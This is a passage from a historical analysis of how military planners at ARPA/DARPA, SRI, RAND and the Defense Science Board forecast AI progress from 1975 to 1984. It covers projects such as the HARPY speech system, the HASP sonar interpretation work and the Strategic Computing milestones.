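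Other researchers at Stanford complained that they did not know what the armed forces needed. In unsigned notes titled *scientific goals, application goals for AI* (1975), they conceded that ARPA's pressure had got their attention. They suggested programming systems with built-in knowledge of physics and mathematics, which might be useful for calculating orbits, and computer-assisted mechanical arms for handling explosives and radioactive materials. They asked the Defense Department whether any of these ideas were relevant.

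McCarthy refused to give a schedule for general intelligence. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1975), he remained confident that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can do, but wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme with a good chance of producing it "in a specific time". He compared the difficulty to that of designing an artificial animal from DNA. In notes of December 1972, he had estimated that it would take between five and five hundred years, because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems.

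McCarthy was more definite about narrower tasks. He thought a programme to match human or even primate vision could not be sure of success, but a development programme could probably produce useful vision for industry, cars and the military, though it was less certain that this would be worth the cost. He therefore did not object to forecasts in general. He thought planners could schedule work if they understood its main problems, but nobody understood the main problems of general intelligence.

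Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, came closest to a plan with dates. In May 1975 he set out what he expected within five years, including practical programs that understood English on limited subjects and programs that did specific office tasks. He considered a general office assistant "well beyond the horizon". He also thought ARPA could shift the field towards defence problems such as interpreting sonar.

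### SRI's fourteen applications

The SRI survey that Earnest had read came much closer to a numerical forecast. It covered 14 applications and gave each a row of ratings from 1 to 10. Two columns rated how much the application mattered, to the Defense Department and to everybody else. Two more rated its difficulty, through how poorly defined the task was and how much technical risk it carried. Another two rated the time and money needed for a laboratory prototype, and the last column was headed "confidence". These are three of the rows:

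| Rating, from 1 to 10 | Interactive map-making | Remotely piloted vehicles | Tactical commander's aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to the Defense Department | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Importance to others | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Poorly defined | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Technical risk | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Time to a prototype | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Effort | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Confidence | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The map-making task was to speed up the tracing of roads, rivers and lakes on aerial photographs, which operators did by hand. SRI proposed that the operator point to one spot in a lake. The computer would then work out what distinguished the lake from its surroundings and draw the whole shoreline, and the operator could correct any mistakes. This avoided the hardest part of vision, because the operator had already recognised the lake. SRI judged the difficulty "remarkably low" and believed that several laboratories already had the necessary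 tools. Earnest agreed that it was a good bet but wanted to keep it small, because he remembered a similar task that had turned into a $40 million "boondoggle".

Remotely piloted vehicles, the forerunners of today's drones, got some of the worst ratings in the survey. A vehicle would have to manoeuvre and do its job using cameras, sonar or other sensors. SRI's staff thought that AI might help, but they could not say how much, partly because most of the airborne projects were highly classified, so the high difficulty rating reflected how little they knew about the task as well as their doubts about the technology. They advised against starting work on this application.

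The commander's aid was for someone like the head of an aircraft squadron, who tracks fuel, spare parts, crews and flight schedules. The computer would manage files, send messages to the right people and raise an alarm when something needed attention. SRI expected that some useful functions could work in a laboratory in the near term. It was less sure how much the system could do, and thought introducing it widely might cause serious organisational problems. SRI rated the aid the most important of the 14 applications, but it was also one of the most expensive.

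The time ratings contain a rough forecast. A 1 meant that a prototype already existed, and a 10 meant a research programme of about five to seven years. If the steps between them were equal, which SRI did not claim, the waiting time for a rating *r* would be:

years = T × (r − 1) / 9

where *T* is between 5 and 7. On that assumption, the map-making prototype was less than a year away, the commander's aid between 2.2 and 3.1 years, and the remotely piloted vehicle between 4.4 and 6.2 years. No application got a 10. Even the hardest, which were these vehicles and a computer model of a country's politics, were implicitly due as prototypes by about 1982.

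That was optimistic, especially as SRI thought eight of the 14 applications, including the commander's aid, would need common-sense reasoning. Those eight had an average time rating of 5.9, against 4.3 for the other six. SRI's staff evidently thought applications needing common sense would take longer to develop, but they still expected a prototype of every one within about seven years. They may have been thinking of programs that needed common sense about only one subject. Earnest was describing a much harder problem, because he wanted machines to cope with whatever mistakes people put into military reports.

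The "confidence" column recorded how thoroughly SRI had studied the task, and therefore how far the staff trusted their own ratings, not the probability of success. Political modelling had a confidence of 8 and a technical risk of 9, which means that the staff felt well informed and thought the project might well fail. The commander's aid had a confidence of 3 and a risk of 4. Reading confidence as the probability of success would make the political model seem more likely to succeed than the commander's aid, when SRI believed the opposite.

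The survey had no criteria for deciding whether a forecast had come true, since a prototype only had to reach some "useful level" of performance. But one can still compare how it ranked the applications by difficulty with later events, because 83 of the 91 possible pairs of applications have different time ratings.

### The money moves

ARPA began to apply Heilmeier's policy within months. In August 1975 Licklider told McCarthy that his latest proposal asked for considerably more money than IPTO had. Headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, because research on mathematical proofs had little bearing on "tangible Defense problems". Licklider thought changes to the vision part would help. Since 1958 McCarthy had been trying to use logic to give machines common sense, which Earnest thought military computers lacked. The pressure for military results therefore fell on one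 of the main attempts to provide it.

Two projects that began before Heilmeier arrived give a better idea of what ARPA's money could produce in five to eight years. One was the speech programme that Roberts started in 1971. The other applied ideas from that programme to detecting submarines by sound.

### Speech: a five-year forecast with numbers

In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy compared the targets for speech with the results at Carnegie Mellon, where he led the work. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the final report of the programme's steering committee, gives the number of speakers.

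| | Target set in 1971 | HARPY in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Five |
| Subject | One restricted task | Retrieving documents |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | Roughly a tenth of that |

The steering committee reported that HARPY recognised 91 per cent of sentences correctly, a 9 per cent error rate compared with Reddy's 5 per cent. Both figures can be right, because a program that transcribes "show me the papers" as "show me these papers" has got the sentence wrong but can still respond correctly.

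HARPY was fast because its builders worked out in advance every sentence it would accept and how each might sound. It then searched this network for the closest match, dropping unpromising routes along the way. If any of ten words can come next at each point in a seven-word sentence, there are 10⁷, or ten million, possible sentences. A program that keeps only the best 50 beginnings after each word considers at most 50 × 10, or 500, continuations per word, and 3,500 in all. HARPY applied the same idea to short segments of sound. However, it could not recognize a sentence outside its network, no matter how simple.

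Other systems did less well. Reddy reported that Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, misunderstood 16 per cent of sentences with HARPY's simple grammar and 26 per cent with a more complex one, although the sentences came from its own training material. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues later claimed in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly, which is right at the limit. A third system, built by the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman, understood about half.

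Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. That is fair if one successful system is enough, as the planners had said it would be. His case is weakest on the number of speakers, since there were only five and HARPY used sound patterns adapted to each. In a separate test on spoken digits, the error rate was 2 per cent with adapted patterns and 7 per cent with general ones, and telephone lines raised it to 11 per cent. Recognising a soldier's speech over a noisy radio would have been much harder than anything the targets required.

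### Listening for submarines

The sonar project, called HASP, was closer to what Heilmeier wanted. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) traces it to 1972, when Roberts suggested using AI to interpret sounds from underwater microphones. Conventional statistical methods seemed to need more computing than anybody could afford. The main expert, a recently retired officer named John Miller, was closely involved in the way that Amarel would later recommend.

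A ship's engine, shaft and propeller each make sound at characteristic frequencies. These appear as lines on an analyst's chart, but the lines of several ships often overlap, fade and return. The HASP program grouped pieces of line into whole lines, lines into sets of related frequencies, sets into sources such as a propeller, and sources into ships. At each stage it applied rules that experts had supplied. Under one rule, if a new piece of line resembled one from a source that had gone silent less than 30 minutes earlier, the program concluded with a confidence of 0.5 that the same source had returned.

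In one example, the program detected two sources whose frequencies were in a ratio typical of a shaft and propeller on the same ship. It assigned both to one vessel and scored four possible classes, which the developers called Cherry (8.4), Iris (6.9), Tulip (6.2) and Poppy (4.8). Because Cherry scored highest, the program recorded another feature that a Cherry's propeller should have, to check against later evidence. Meanwhile, it could use information about shipping lanes and intelligence reports. The framework came from Hearsay-II, which combined guesses about sounds, words and phrases in a similar way.

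HASP could therefore do a little of what Earnest had asked for. It maintained several uncertain explanations at once, and it tracked ships on the principle that they "can't just disappear, or appear, from nowhere". But people had written each rule for this one task, so the program could not have applied the same principle to other objects, such as lorries.

HASP also relied on people to pick out the lines in the signals and describe them to the program, until the project ended in the autumn of 1975. Its successor, SIAP, automated that step from 1976. Between December 1976 and March 1978, the MITRE Corporation compared the program with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments. In the first, on a restricted scene, it performed about as well as an expert. In the second, which combined several groups of microphones, it did as well as one analyst and better than the other. In the third,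 with automatic processing of the signals, its description of the scene was very similar to the analysts', but it reported significantly more ships or other contacts than they did.

Those extra contacts were errors. The signal-processing software that the sponsor had insisted on split broad lines into several narrow ones, so one source could look like several. New rules later removed most of the problem. The comparison with experts is impressive, but it involved only two analysts, and the program's developers wrote the published account.

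SIAP ended early in 1980 after a demonstration on real ocean data in real time. This was about six years later than RAND's weapons panel had expected computers to be correlating intelligence in operations, and SIAP handled only one kind of intelligence. In 1982 Nii and colleagues were still describing how the system would perform "if" the Navy deployed it, and they expected its successors to assist sonar analysts instead of working alone.

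## Two Pentagon studies of battlefield AI, 1982 and 1984

In 1975 SRI's staff rated 14 possible military uses of AI, and their ratings implied that all 14 would have laboratory prototypes by about 1982. In May 1982 SRI finished a much larger study for the Army, *R&D Plan for Army Applications of AI/Robotics* (Brown, Fowler and colleagues, 1982). It set out the research the Army would need to pay for up to 2000, and its dates were much more cautious than those implied by the 1975 ratings.

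### A hundred ideas and ten examples

The SRI team first looked for earlier work and found 325 studies since 1976 that were relevant to possible Army uses of AI and robots. The largest group, 69 studies, dealt with recognising, tracking and attacking targets. The team found no sign that the Army had put any such system into service.

To generate its own ideas, the team analyzed combat and combat support in six ways, by enemy threat, Army unit, equipment, function, environment and personnel. A problem missed in one analysis might turn up in another. Continuous combat, for instance, came up both as a Soviet threat and as a difficulty for American units. The analyses produced 100 concepts, including advice programs, such as a "Water Finder", and weapons, such as an "Infantry Robotic Grenade".

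The team then sorted the concepts into ten categories, grouping those that needed similar technical advances and belonged to a recognisable military activity. SRI studied one example from each category in detail.

| Category | Concepts | Example | Could a simpler version start in 1982? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human/equipment interface aids | 5 | Division Commander's Quick Data-Access System | Yes |
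| Planning and monitoring aids | 10 | Brigade Mission Planning Aid | Yes |
| Expert advisors | 5 | Emergency Repair and Maintenance Advisor | No |
| Data assimilation and access aids | 7 | Interrogation Support System | No |
| Handling support systems | 12 | Tank Ammunition Handler | Yes |
| Support systems | 23 | Mine Clearer | Yes |
| Situation assessment systems | 6 | Tactical Threat Projection System | No |
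| System controllers | 12 | Safe Return Controller | No |
| Weapons | 6 | Light Fighting Sentry | No |
| Information collectors | 14 | River Reconnaissance System | No |

SRI also estimated when the Army could begin developing each example with all the abilities in its description. Only four could start within ten years, another four could start between then and 2000, and the last two would have to wait until 2000.

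These were dates for starting work on a military system, after researchers had supplied the missing techniques, not for delivering it. If development took eight years, a machine with a start date of 2000 would reach the troops in 2008.

Brown and colleagues warned readers not to treat their examples as a forecast of what the Army would get. They had picked mostly long-range examples because those would show what research was missing. They called their speculation about future progress "risky and controversial", but thought nobody could plan research without it.

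### From an example to a list of research topics

SRI based its research plan on technology gaps, the differences between what existing techniques could do and what a proposed system needed. For example, the Division Commander's Quick Data-Access System needed to recognise a commander's words, understand his question, and answer with text or graphics.

Commercial speech recognisers in 1982 could generally recognise fewer than 100 words. They had to be trained for each speaker and could only handle words spoken one at a time. Commercial database programs could answer a question such as "Which utility helicopters are mission ready?", but they couldn't follow a conversation. If an officer asked about the status of squadron A and then asked which utility helicopters were ready, the program would list every ready helicopter in the database instead of only those in squadron A. SRI therefore listed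 the interpretation of longer dialogues as a research problem.

The team listed 97 specific research topics under 11 headings. Planning had the most, with 16, followed by expert systems with 13 and computer vision with 12. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to one narrow field. Nearly half of the topics, 45 in all, concerned reasoning, which covered planning, expert systems, monitoring situations and combining information. The rest concerned seeing, moving, handling objects and using language. These counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since one topic might take a year and another might take fifty.

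SRI called for planning beyond what STRIPS could do in 1970. The River Reconnaissance System had to make a plan and monitor it while carrying it out. If a river bank gave way under the robot, the program had to notice that the last step had failed and find another route.

The 11 headings did not include common sense, but SRI asked for much of it under other names. The team defined reasoning as the ability to cope with unforeseen, incomplete, uncertain or perhaps conflicting information, which is close to what Earnest had wanted in 1975. The Interrogation Support System, for example, had to detect conflicts, combine information and pose new questions, much as Earnest's officer did with his two destroyer reports.

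Programs also needed common sense to understand language. A program has to interpret "Can you reach the salt?" as a request for the salt. If a mechanic says "I've done it", the program has to have kept track of whether the conversation was about tightening a nut or removing an air filter. Splitting common sense into such problems gave researchers something definite to work on, but the 97 topics may have been less separate than they looked, because each could depend on the same enormous stock of everyday knowledge.

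Analogy was not among the headings either, although Winston had stressed its importance in 1975. SRI's list of the purposes of reasoning included planning, diagnosis and recognising a situation, but not analogy.

### The Light Fighting Sentry

A robot sentry would stay awake while an army fought day and night, and it could replace soldiers in the most exposed positions. SRI's design for one included a means of moving, sensors, weapons, a power supply and a way to communicate with people. The robot's programs had to navigate, monitor the situation, react to it and take defensive action.

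Suppose the sentry is guarding a track through a wood when something moves behind a bush. The sentry has to make out a partly hidden shape, identify it, judge whether it is hostile, and choose between firing, raising the alarm and waiting.

The vision systems that companies sold in 1982 could recognise a limited number of objects from their silhouettes, but only if the camera looked straight down, the contrast was strong and no object overlapped another. Laboratory programs could fill in some hidden edges when given the shapes to expect. Interpreting natural outdoor scenes was still a subject for basic research.

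Better cameras would not have solved this problem, because solid-state cameras already produced information much faster than a large conventional computer could process it. SRI expected the best resolution to rise from 800 by 800 picture elements to 2,000 by 2,000 within about ten years, but for interpreting the pictures it mostly listed unsolved problems. One was recognising lakes, pebbles, mud and quicksand, which a sentry would have to do before it could safely leave the track.

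Even a sentry with perfect vision would have to judge intentions. A figure behind a bush might be an enemy, a farmer or an American returning from patrol with a captured rifle. SRI included a component for "situation monitoring and reacting" in its design but didn't explain how to build it.

SRI called the sentry a long-range example, so it was presumably one of the six whose development could not begin before 1992. The team still wanted the Army to pay for the research, because many other machines would need mobility, navigation and target identification. RAND's 1964 weapons panel had expected robot sentries to be operational by 1984, but in 1982 SRI did not think the Army was ready to start developing even a simple one.

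### Why four weaker machines could start at once

SRI thought the Army could start on four of the examples immediately, with little or no new research, if it accepted less capable machines. The Tank Ammunition Handler shows why this helps. More than a hundred companies were already making robot arms, and the largest arms could lift several hundred pounds. But most robot hands were clumsy clamps, and engineers usually had to design a new one for each task that a large arm performed. This would seriously limit a general-purpose robot, but it matters much less for a machine that only lifts tank ammunition.

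Similarly, a first version of the commander's data system could accept only questions that were complete in themselves. SRI advised the Army, which had already begun developing a mine clearer, to prioritize research on navigation and locating mines. The team hoped the Army could improve these early machines by replacing parts, especially the software.

This was sensible advice, since it would give soldiers something to use and criticise within a few years. But it meant that one name covered machines that were much harder to build than others. By SRI's estimate, a 1982 prediction that a mission planning aid could be developed straight away would have been right for the weak version, but possibly years too early for the full one.

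### How far to trust a date built from gaps

The logic of SRI's method is easy to write down. If a machine needs *n* missing techniques, and technique *i* becomes available in year *gᵢ*, the earliest year in which development can start is

D = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

Suppose a sentry needs navigation, available in 1990, planning, available in 1993, and outdoor vision, available in 1997. Development can start in 1997, when the last of the three is ready. Getting navigation two years sooner would not change that date, but a three-year delay in vision would move it to 2000. A forecaster who uses this method has to say which technique is holding the machine back, and others can then dispute that judgment.

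The method also tends to give dates that are too early, because adding an overlooked gap to the formula can make *D* later or leave it unchanged, but never make it earlier. A team that lists three of five gaps will therefore be right only if the other two happen to close in time. However, the date could be much too late if researchers find a way around a gap, for instance with a new technique that removes several of the old problems at once.

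SRI found that many of its examples needed the same techniques. For example, the mine clearer, the sentry and the river robot all had to navigate. The Army could save money by using the same research for several machines, but the overlap also means that the ten start dates were not independent forecasts. If SRI was ten years too optimistic about navigation, its dates for all three machines could have been too early.

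### The Defense Science Board's seven applications

In January 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, asked the Defense Science Board for a list of high-priority military uses of AI. He told its task force to assume that compact, powerful computers would be available by the 1990s. An important part of the forecast therefore came from DeLauer, and the task force did not have to examine how anyone would build the computers.

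Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, chaired the task force. He was a geneticist who had worked on DENDRAL, one of the first expert systems. DARPA sponsored the task force and provided its executive secretary. Feigenbaum, Winston and Newell were among the people who briefed it, and so was Heilmeier, who by then worked for Texas Instruments.

The seven applications in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) were:

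- autonomous vehicles in the air, on land and under water
- battle assessment and battle management
- a computer "associate" for pilots
- electronic warfare
- ballistic missile defence
- warfare simulation
- logistics management

Some of these needed AI much more than others. William Perry and Duane Adams, who wrote the appendix on missile defence, thought that a defensive system did not appear to need AI for its main job. They expected engineers to understand tasks such as tracking targets and assigning weapons well enough to use ordinary programs, which would also be faster. They were much more worried about the size of the software, which they compared to the Great Wall of China, and said it might take as long to build with existing tools.

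The case for AI was stronger in electronic warfare. Robert Everett and James Croke estimated that 5,000 radio signals might turn on or off every second in part of the spectrum. Planners had to decide which enemy signals to jam, with which aircraft, and when, without jamming their own side's radios. A machine would have to do most of this planning, because frequent human intervention would slow it down too much.

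The task force endorsed DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme, but warned readers not to assume that anyone knew exactly how to do the hardest parts. It listed vision for a land vehicle, free conversation between a pilot and a computer, and combining reports into a picture of a changing battle. In each area, computer scientists could solve only "primitive toy problems".

### From the laboratory to life or death

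To show how much expert systems still had to improve, the task force compared a typical laboratory demonstration with a system on which lives depended.

| | Laboratory demonstration | Life-or-death use | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Time allowed for a response | 1 day | 1 second | 86,400 times faster |

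The three differences multiply. Suppose a program simply checks every rule against every item. In the laboratory it makes 100 × 10,000, or a million, checks in a day. In battle it has to make 10,000 × 10,000,000, or 100 billion, in a second. It must therefore work about

1,000 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 billion

times as fast. The task force could envisage computers at least ten thousand times faster than those of 1984. A gain of ten thousand would still leave the program about 860,000 times too slow, so it would have to save the rest by ignoring rules and facts that did not matter. Real expert systems already ignored many, which makes the calculation a worst case. But deciding what is irrelevant is itself a difficult problem, as McCarthy had found in 1958.

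Collecting the rules was another obstacle. Until recently, the task force wrote, expert systems had cost about $1,000 per rule. At that price, 10,000 rules would cost $10 million, and the 100,000 that some systems might need would cost $100 million. The task force recommended developing programs that could read and understand text and add to their own knowledge without a human reader. Such programs would have removed much of the expense, but building them required first solving one of the hardest problems in AI.

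The table also leaves out a difference in how acceptable wrong answers are. Gevarter listed some tolerance of wrong answers among the typical features of AI programs, because they use rules of thumb to search for a satisfactory solution. That tolerance is acceptable in a program that suggests where to look for oil, but much less so in one that has a second to decide whether an aircraft is hostile.

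### The members sign their disagreements

Lederberg wrote that the task force's members had "authentically diverse expectations about the pace of success". They agreed that AI was important and that the armed forces should introduce new computers step by step, but disagreed, mainly about when the applications could arrive. Some also feared that bold promises would distort the Pentagon's purchases for the next decade. The task force printed appendices under their authors' names, each with a warning that other members might disagree, instead of settling on a compromise date.

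| Authors | What they discussed | When they expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Herzfeld, Osborn and Rosa | Demonstrations of unmanned aircraft that find or attack targets on their own | By the early 1990s, if the services gave them enough priority |
| Herzfeld, Osborn and Rosa | A robot scout that drives at up to 60 km/h and recognises roads, landmarks and obstacles | Possible with the AI expected in the next ten years |
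| Shutler and Shields | A program that combines a pilot's sensor data and helps with decisions | Too late for aircraft whose technology was fixed in the 1980s |
| Brooks | Widespread use of AI breakthroughs in the field | Not by the early 1990s |
| Brooks | Battle plans made by a machine | Not on DARPA's schedule |
| Everett | Autonomous machines that are very important in war | "At some time" |

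None of them attached a probability to a date. Charles Herzfeld, a former director of ARPA, and his two co-authors made the boldest forecasts. They described a robot scout that would explore routes in enemy territory, identify targets and report its findings. They admitted that obstacles on the ground made the task harder for land vehicles than for aircraft or submarines, and suggested that researchers first demonstrate a vehicle that could simply cross varied terrain.

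Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, considered the same vehicle a poor investment even if somebody could build it. In his view, machine vision was so far behind what the task required that "one cannot project a credible development path". He thought a research problem should be ripe as well as challenging, and that this one was not yet ripe.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Herzfeld and his co-authors described what would be possible "given" the AI they expected in ten years. Brooks disputed that premise, because he doubted that this AI would arrive. Both sides could have agreed that a robot scout would be feasible once computers could interpret outdoor scenes reliably. The main question was when that would happen, and Herzfeld's appendix contains little evidence about it.

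Brooks thought engineers could build a useful pilot's associate if they put a modest version into real aircraft early and improved it with the pilots' help. His strongest doubts were about battle management, where he found it inconceivable that a sane person would rely on a machine's plan in the time DARPA allowed. He pointed out that machines were very primitive at planning, compared with diagnosing faults, and even worse at combining information in real time.

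Philip Shutler, a retired Marine general, and William Shields took a similar view of aircraft. They ranked possible uses of AI by difficulty, from managing maintenance records, which they thought could bring early results, to combining data from many sensors. The Army planned to start full-scale development of a new helicopter in 1987, but accepted that AI would not be available for the first version. It intended to add more advanced technology in 1992.

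John Cushman, a retired Army general, raised a different problem with battle management. Expert systems get their rules from experts, but he thought modern combined warfare had no real experts because nobody had fought such a war. He proposed running realistic simulations and collecting rules from the commanders who won. Those rules could only be as good as the simulation, since a commander who learned to beat a simulated Soviet army might still lose to the real one.

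Cushman also had evidence that even automation without AI was slow to reach practical use. The task force had found a 1961 military film about an automated operations centre that the Army was developing in a van. Twenty years later, Army commanders in the field had few if any of the aids the film described.

### Faster computers or better understanding?

The members also disagreed about what was limiting AI. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA and two colleagues argued for parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. They thought a machine interpreting 30 pictures a second might need 30 billion or more operations a second, while conventional single processors would become at most 10 to 100 times faster in the next decade. Ohlander had a professional interest in the answer because he managed research programmes at DARPA, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

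Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation, doubted that a thousandfold increase in computing power would be "particularly helpful at this time". His example was SAGE, the air defence system of the 1950s, which tracked more than 100 aircraft, guided interceptors and kept records on a computer that performed fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. He had noticed that people used all the computing power they had and then wanted more. He thought they should understand and simplify a task before automating it, and start with the most numerous and least expert jobs. He called the idea that AI might solve problems people did not understand "both unreasonable and dangerous", at least for the time being.

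Everett's argument is convincing for command systems, where a badly designed procedure remains bad on a faster computer. It is weaker for vision, because a program that needs 30 billion operations a second can't run in real time on a machine that does a thousandth of that, however well the program's designers understand the problem. The task force as a whole wanted much faster hardware, but expected the development of AI techniques to be the slowest part of the work.

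Brooks proposed investing in a cheap one-chip computer that could be used everywhere. He thought it would help American defence in the 1990s more than any other computer development. It would perform 10 to 100 million instructions a second and have 2 to 16 megabytes of memory, and he expected the armed forces to be able to build it into weapons and support systems by the early 1990s. Computers of about this description were on sale by then. His forecast was unusually specific, but it was easier to make than Herzfeld's because it extended an existing trend and did not require a discovery about how to make machines see.

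### Was the caution typical?

Gevarter, a sympathetic outsider, wrote that intelligent programs were moving out of the laboratory into practical applications, and that the field had begun to win economic and popular acclaim in the 1980s. Brooks reported that in a year of study the task force had found only two, or perhaps three, expert systems in real operational use. The two statements are compatible, since a few successful programs can attract a lot of publicity, but they would have given a military planner very different impressions.

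Gevarter also reported that the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to launch the field predicted that in 25 years computers would do all the work while people enjoyed themselves. In 1981 five of them sat on a conference panel and recalled their excessive optimism. Gevarter listed the difficulty of handling broad subjects, such as common sense, among the lessons of the field's first 15 years. That supports Brooks's view of battle management, a very broad subject, and SRI's decision to begin with narrow machines.

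Gevarter's overview, however, is only a partly independent check. He thanked a David Brown of SRI, probably the leader of the Army study, for reviewing his draft. He also thanked Jude Franklin of the Navy's AI centre, whose survey of military projects the task force used. The Defense Science Board listed Gevarter's work in its bibliography. Because these people read one another's reports, their agreement about the difficulty of common sense is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would have been.

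### What Delphi would have shown

SRI and the Defense Science Board provided different information from a RAND-style Delphi panel, which would have given a median date for the robot scout and a range around it. SRI's plan showed the Army which techniques a sentry lacked and which other machines also lacked them. But its estimates did not show whether its eight authors had agreed easily or compromised. A panel's interquartile range would have given at least some idea of that.

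The Defense Science Board made the disagreement much easier to see. In a Delphi study, Brooks's objections would have been anonymous, but Lederberg let him publish them under his own name. Readers could consider each author's experience and interests as well as the arguments. But people who sign their views face the pressures that Delphi's anonymity was meant to remove. An officer, for instance, may hesitate to contradict the agency that employs him. The signed appendices also didn't show how many of the other members agreed with Herzfeld and how many with Brooks.

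The three methods could have worked well together. The chance of a robot scout by 1994 is the chance that outdoor vision is good enough by then, multiplied by the chance of building the vehicle if it is:

P(scout) = P(vision) × P(scout, given vision)

Suppose Herzfeld had put the first figure at 60 per cent and Brooks at 5 per cent, and both had put the second at 80 per cent. Their forecasts would have been 48 per cent and 4 per cent, and everyone could have seen that they disagreed only about vision. DARPA could then have set a test for vision in, say, 1987 and asked both men to revise their figures. No member gave such figures, so DeLauer's office could not tell from the report how much its advisers disagreed.

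## Strategic Computing: forecasts turned into a ten-year schedule

In October 1983, while the Defense Science Board's task force was still divided over when battlefield AI might arrive, DARPA set dates for it in *Strategic Computing* (1983). The plan was to build military machines that would see, understand speech, plan and reason, with objectives for specific years up to 1993. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Fikes and Garvey (2020), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put DARPA's commitment over the planned ten years at $1 billion.

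DARPA later commissioned a history of the programme, but withdrew its support before the historians had finished. That history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), traces the dates to a disagreement between two of the agency's managers. Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO, wanted to improve the whole field and see which uses emerged, because he thought many lines of research might lead to intelligent machines but nobody could choose the end point in advance. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted products that generals and members of Congress could picture. Cooper largely won, and the final plan had three military applications, each with a chart of dates. It also included a note from Kahn's side of the argument, explaining that the charts would change as researchers made discoveries.

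A July 1983 draft had acknowledged that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs". Roland and Shiman point out that nobody can say when a breakthrough will come. The application designers had to start work without knowing what the new technology would look like.

### Three machines to pull the rest

DARPA used a story about a radar to explain what was wrong with existing military computers. The radar was supposed to follow aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, four planes approached it in a tight group and fanned out in four directions as they came over the horizon. The computer aimed at the average of their positions. In the simplest case, the planes leave one point at the same speed *v*, one going left, one right, one up and one down. After time *t* their average position is

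[(−vt, 0) + (vt, 0) + (0, vt) + (0, −vt)] / 4 = (0, 0)

which is where they started. The radar jittered around a patch of empty sky and lost all four. The remedy was simple, but soldiers in the field couldn't program it. Engineers had to reproduce the problem at home, write new software and fly it out, which took several days even as a crash programme. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises, or at least machines whose rules people could change quickly.

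The three applications were:

- For the Army, a land vehicle that could travel up to 50 km across country on its own. It would plan a route from a digital map, drive at up to 60 km/h, avoid obstacles, identify targets and report what it found.
- For the Air Force, a pilot's associate that would watch the aircraft's systems, diagnose faults, suggest tactics and take spoken orders. Each pilot would train his own.
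- For the Navy, a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. It would guess what the enemy intended, propose courses of action, simulate their results and write the orders for the one the commander chose. After each phase of the battle it would revise its own rules.

DARPA expected these machines to "pull" the rest of the research along. The vehicle needed vision, the associate needed speech recognition in a noisy cockpit, and the naval system needed to understand English. All three needed expert systems. These programs would need faster computers, most of them parallel, which would in turn need better chips.

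The programme planned to spend $295 million from 1984 to 1986, of which $48 million, or 16 per cent, was for the three applications. Research on AI, computers and chips was to get $159 million, and most of the rest was for shared equipment and services. At first, then, the applications were mainly a way to choose research and justify it to the people paying for it.

DARPA was most confident about expert systems. It wrote that methods for capturing practical knowledge, "common sense, and expert knowledge" had solidified and were coming into wide use. The claim about common sense was surprising, since Gevarter still called it the hardest thing to model a year later. Looking back, Fikes and Garvey write that if-then rules gave useful results but could not replace a human expert's decisions. All three applications relied on such rules for their reasoning, so a mistake about them would affect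 all three.

### The milestones

DARPA dated its objectives by fiscal year, so its 1986 began in October 1985. The vehicle's speeds come from a summary of the plan in the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

| | 1985–1987 | 1988–1990 | 1992–1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on roads | 10 km/h (1985); avoid fixed obstacles about 100 m apart (1986) | 80 km/h (1990) | |
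| Vehicle off roads | 5 km/h (1987) | 10 km/h (1989) | |
| Vision | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects (1986) | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain (1988); landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain (1990) | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings (1992) |
| Speech in severe noise | 100 words, one known speaker (1986) | 200 words, any speaker (1989) | |
| Speech in quieter places | | 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker (1988) | 10,000 words, any speaker (1992) |
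| Written English | Questions and commands to a database (1986) | Paragraphs of intelligence on air threats (1988); conversation about a plan (1990) | Streams of text, with several users (1993) |

DARPA specified how many rules an expert system would have and how many the computer could "fire" (examine and respond to) per second.

| | Rules | Rules fired per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typical system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 |
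| Vehicle navigation | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | Not given |
| Goal for expert systems in general | 30,000 | 12,000 |

The vehicle therefore needed about three times as many rules as a typical system but had to run them 70 to 140 times as fast. Faster hardware could supply the speed, but engineers would still have to find out whether the 6,500 rules were the right ones and whether a muddy field would require another thousand. DARPA warned that the rates were only for comparison, since later rules would be more complicated.

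These milestones were much more precise than most of the forecasts of the 1960s. The speech objectives specified the vocabulary, the noise and whether the machine had to know the speaker. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that many of the benchmarks came from what the applications needed. But DARPA mostly left out error rates, so a program could be said to recognise 10,000 words even if it got a third of them wrong and was too unreliable for an admiral to use. One exception was a program for sorting and storing information from text, which had to be at least 95 per cent accurate. Another was the pilot's associate. DARPA planned to measure how well pilots fought with and without it on instrumented combat ranges, which was as good a test as any forecaster of the period proposed.

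### From 60 km/h to billions of instructions a second

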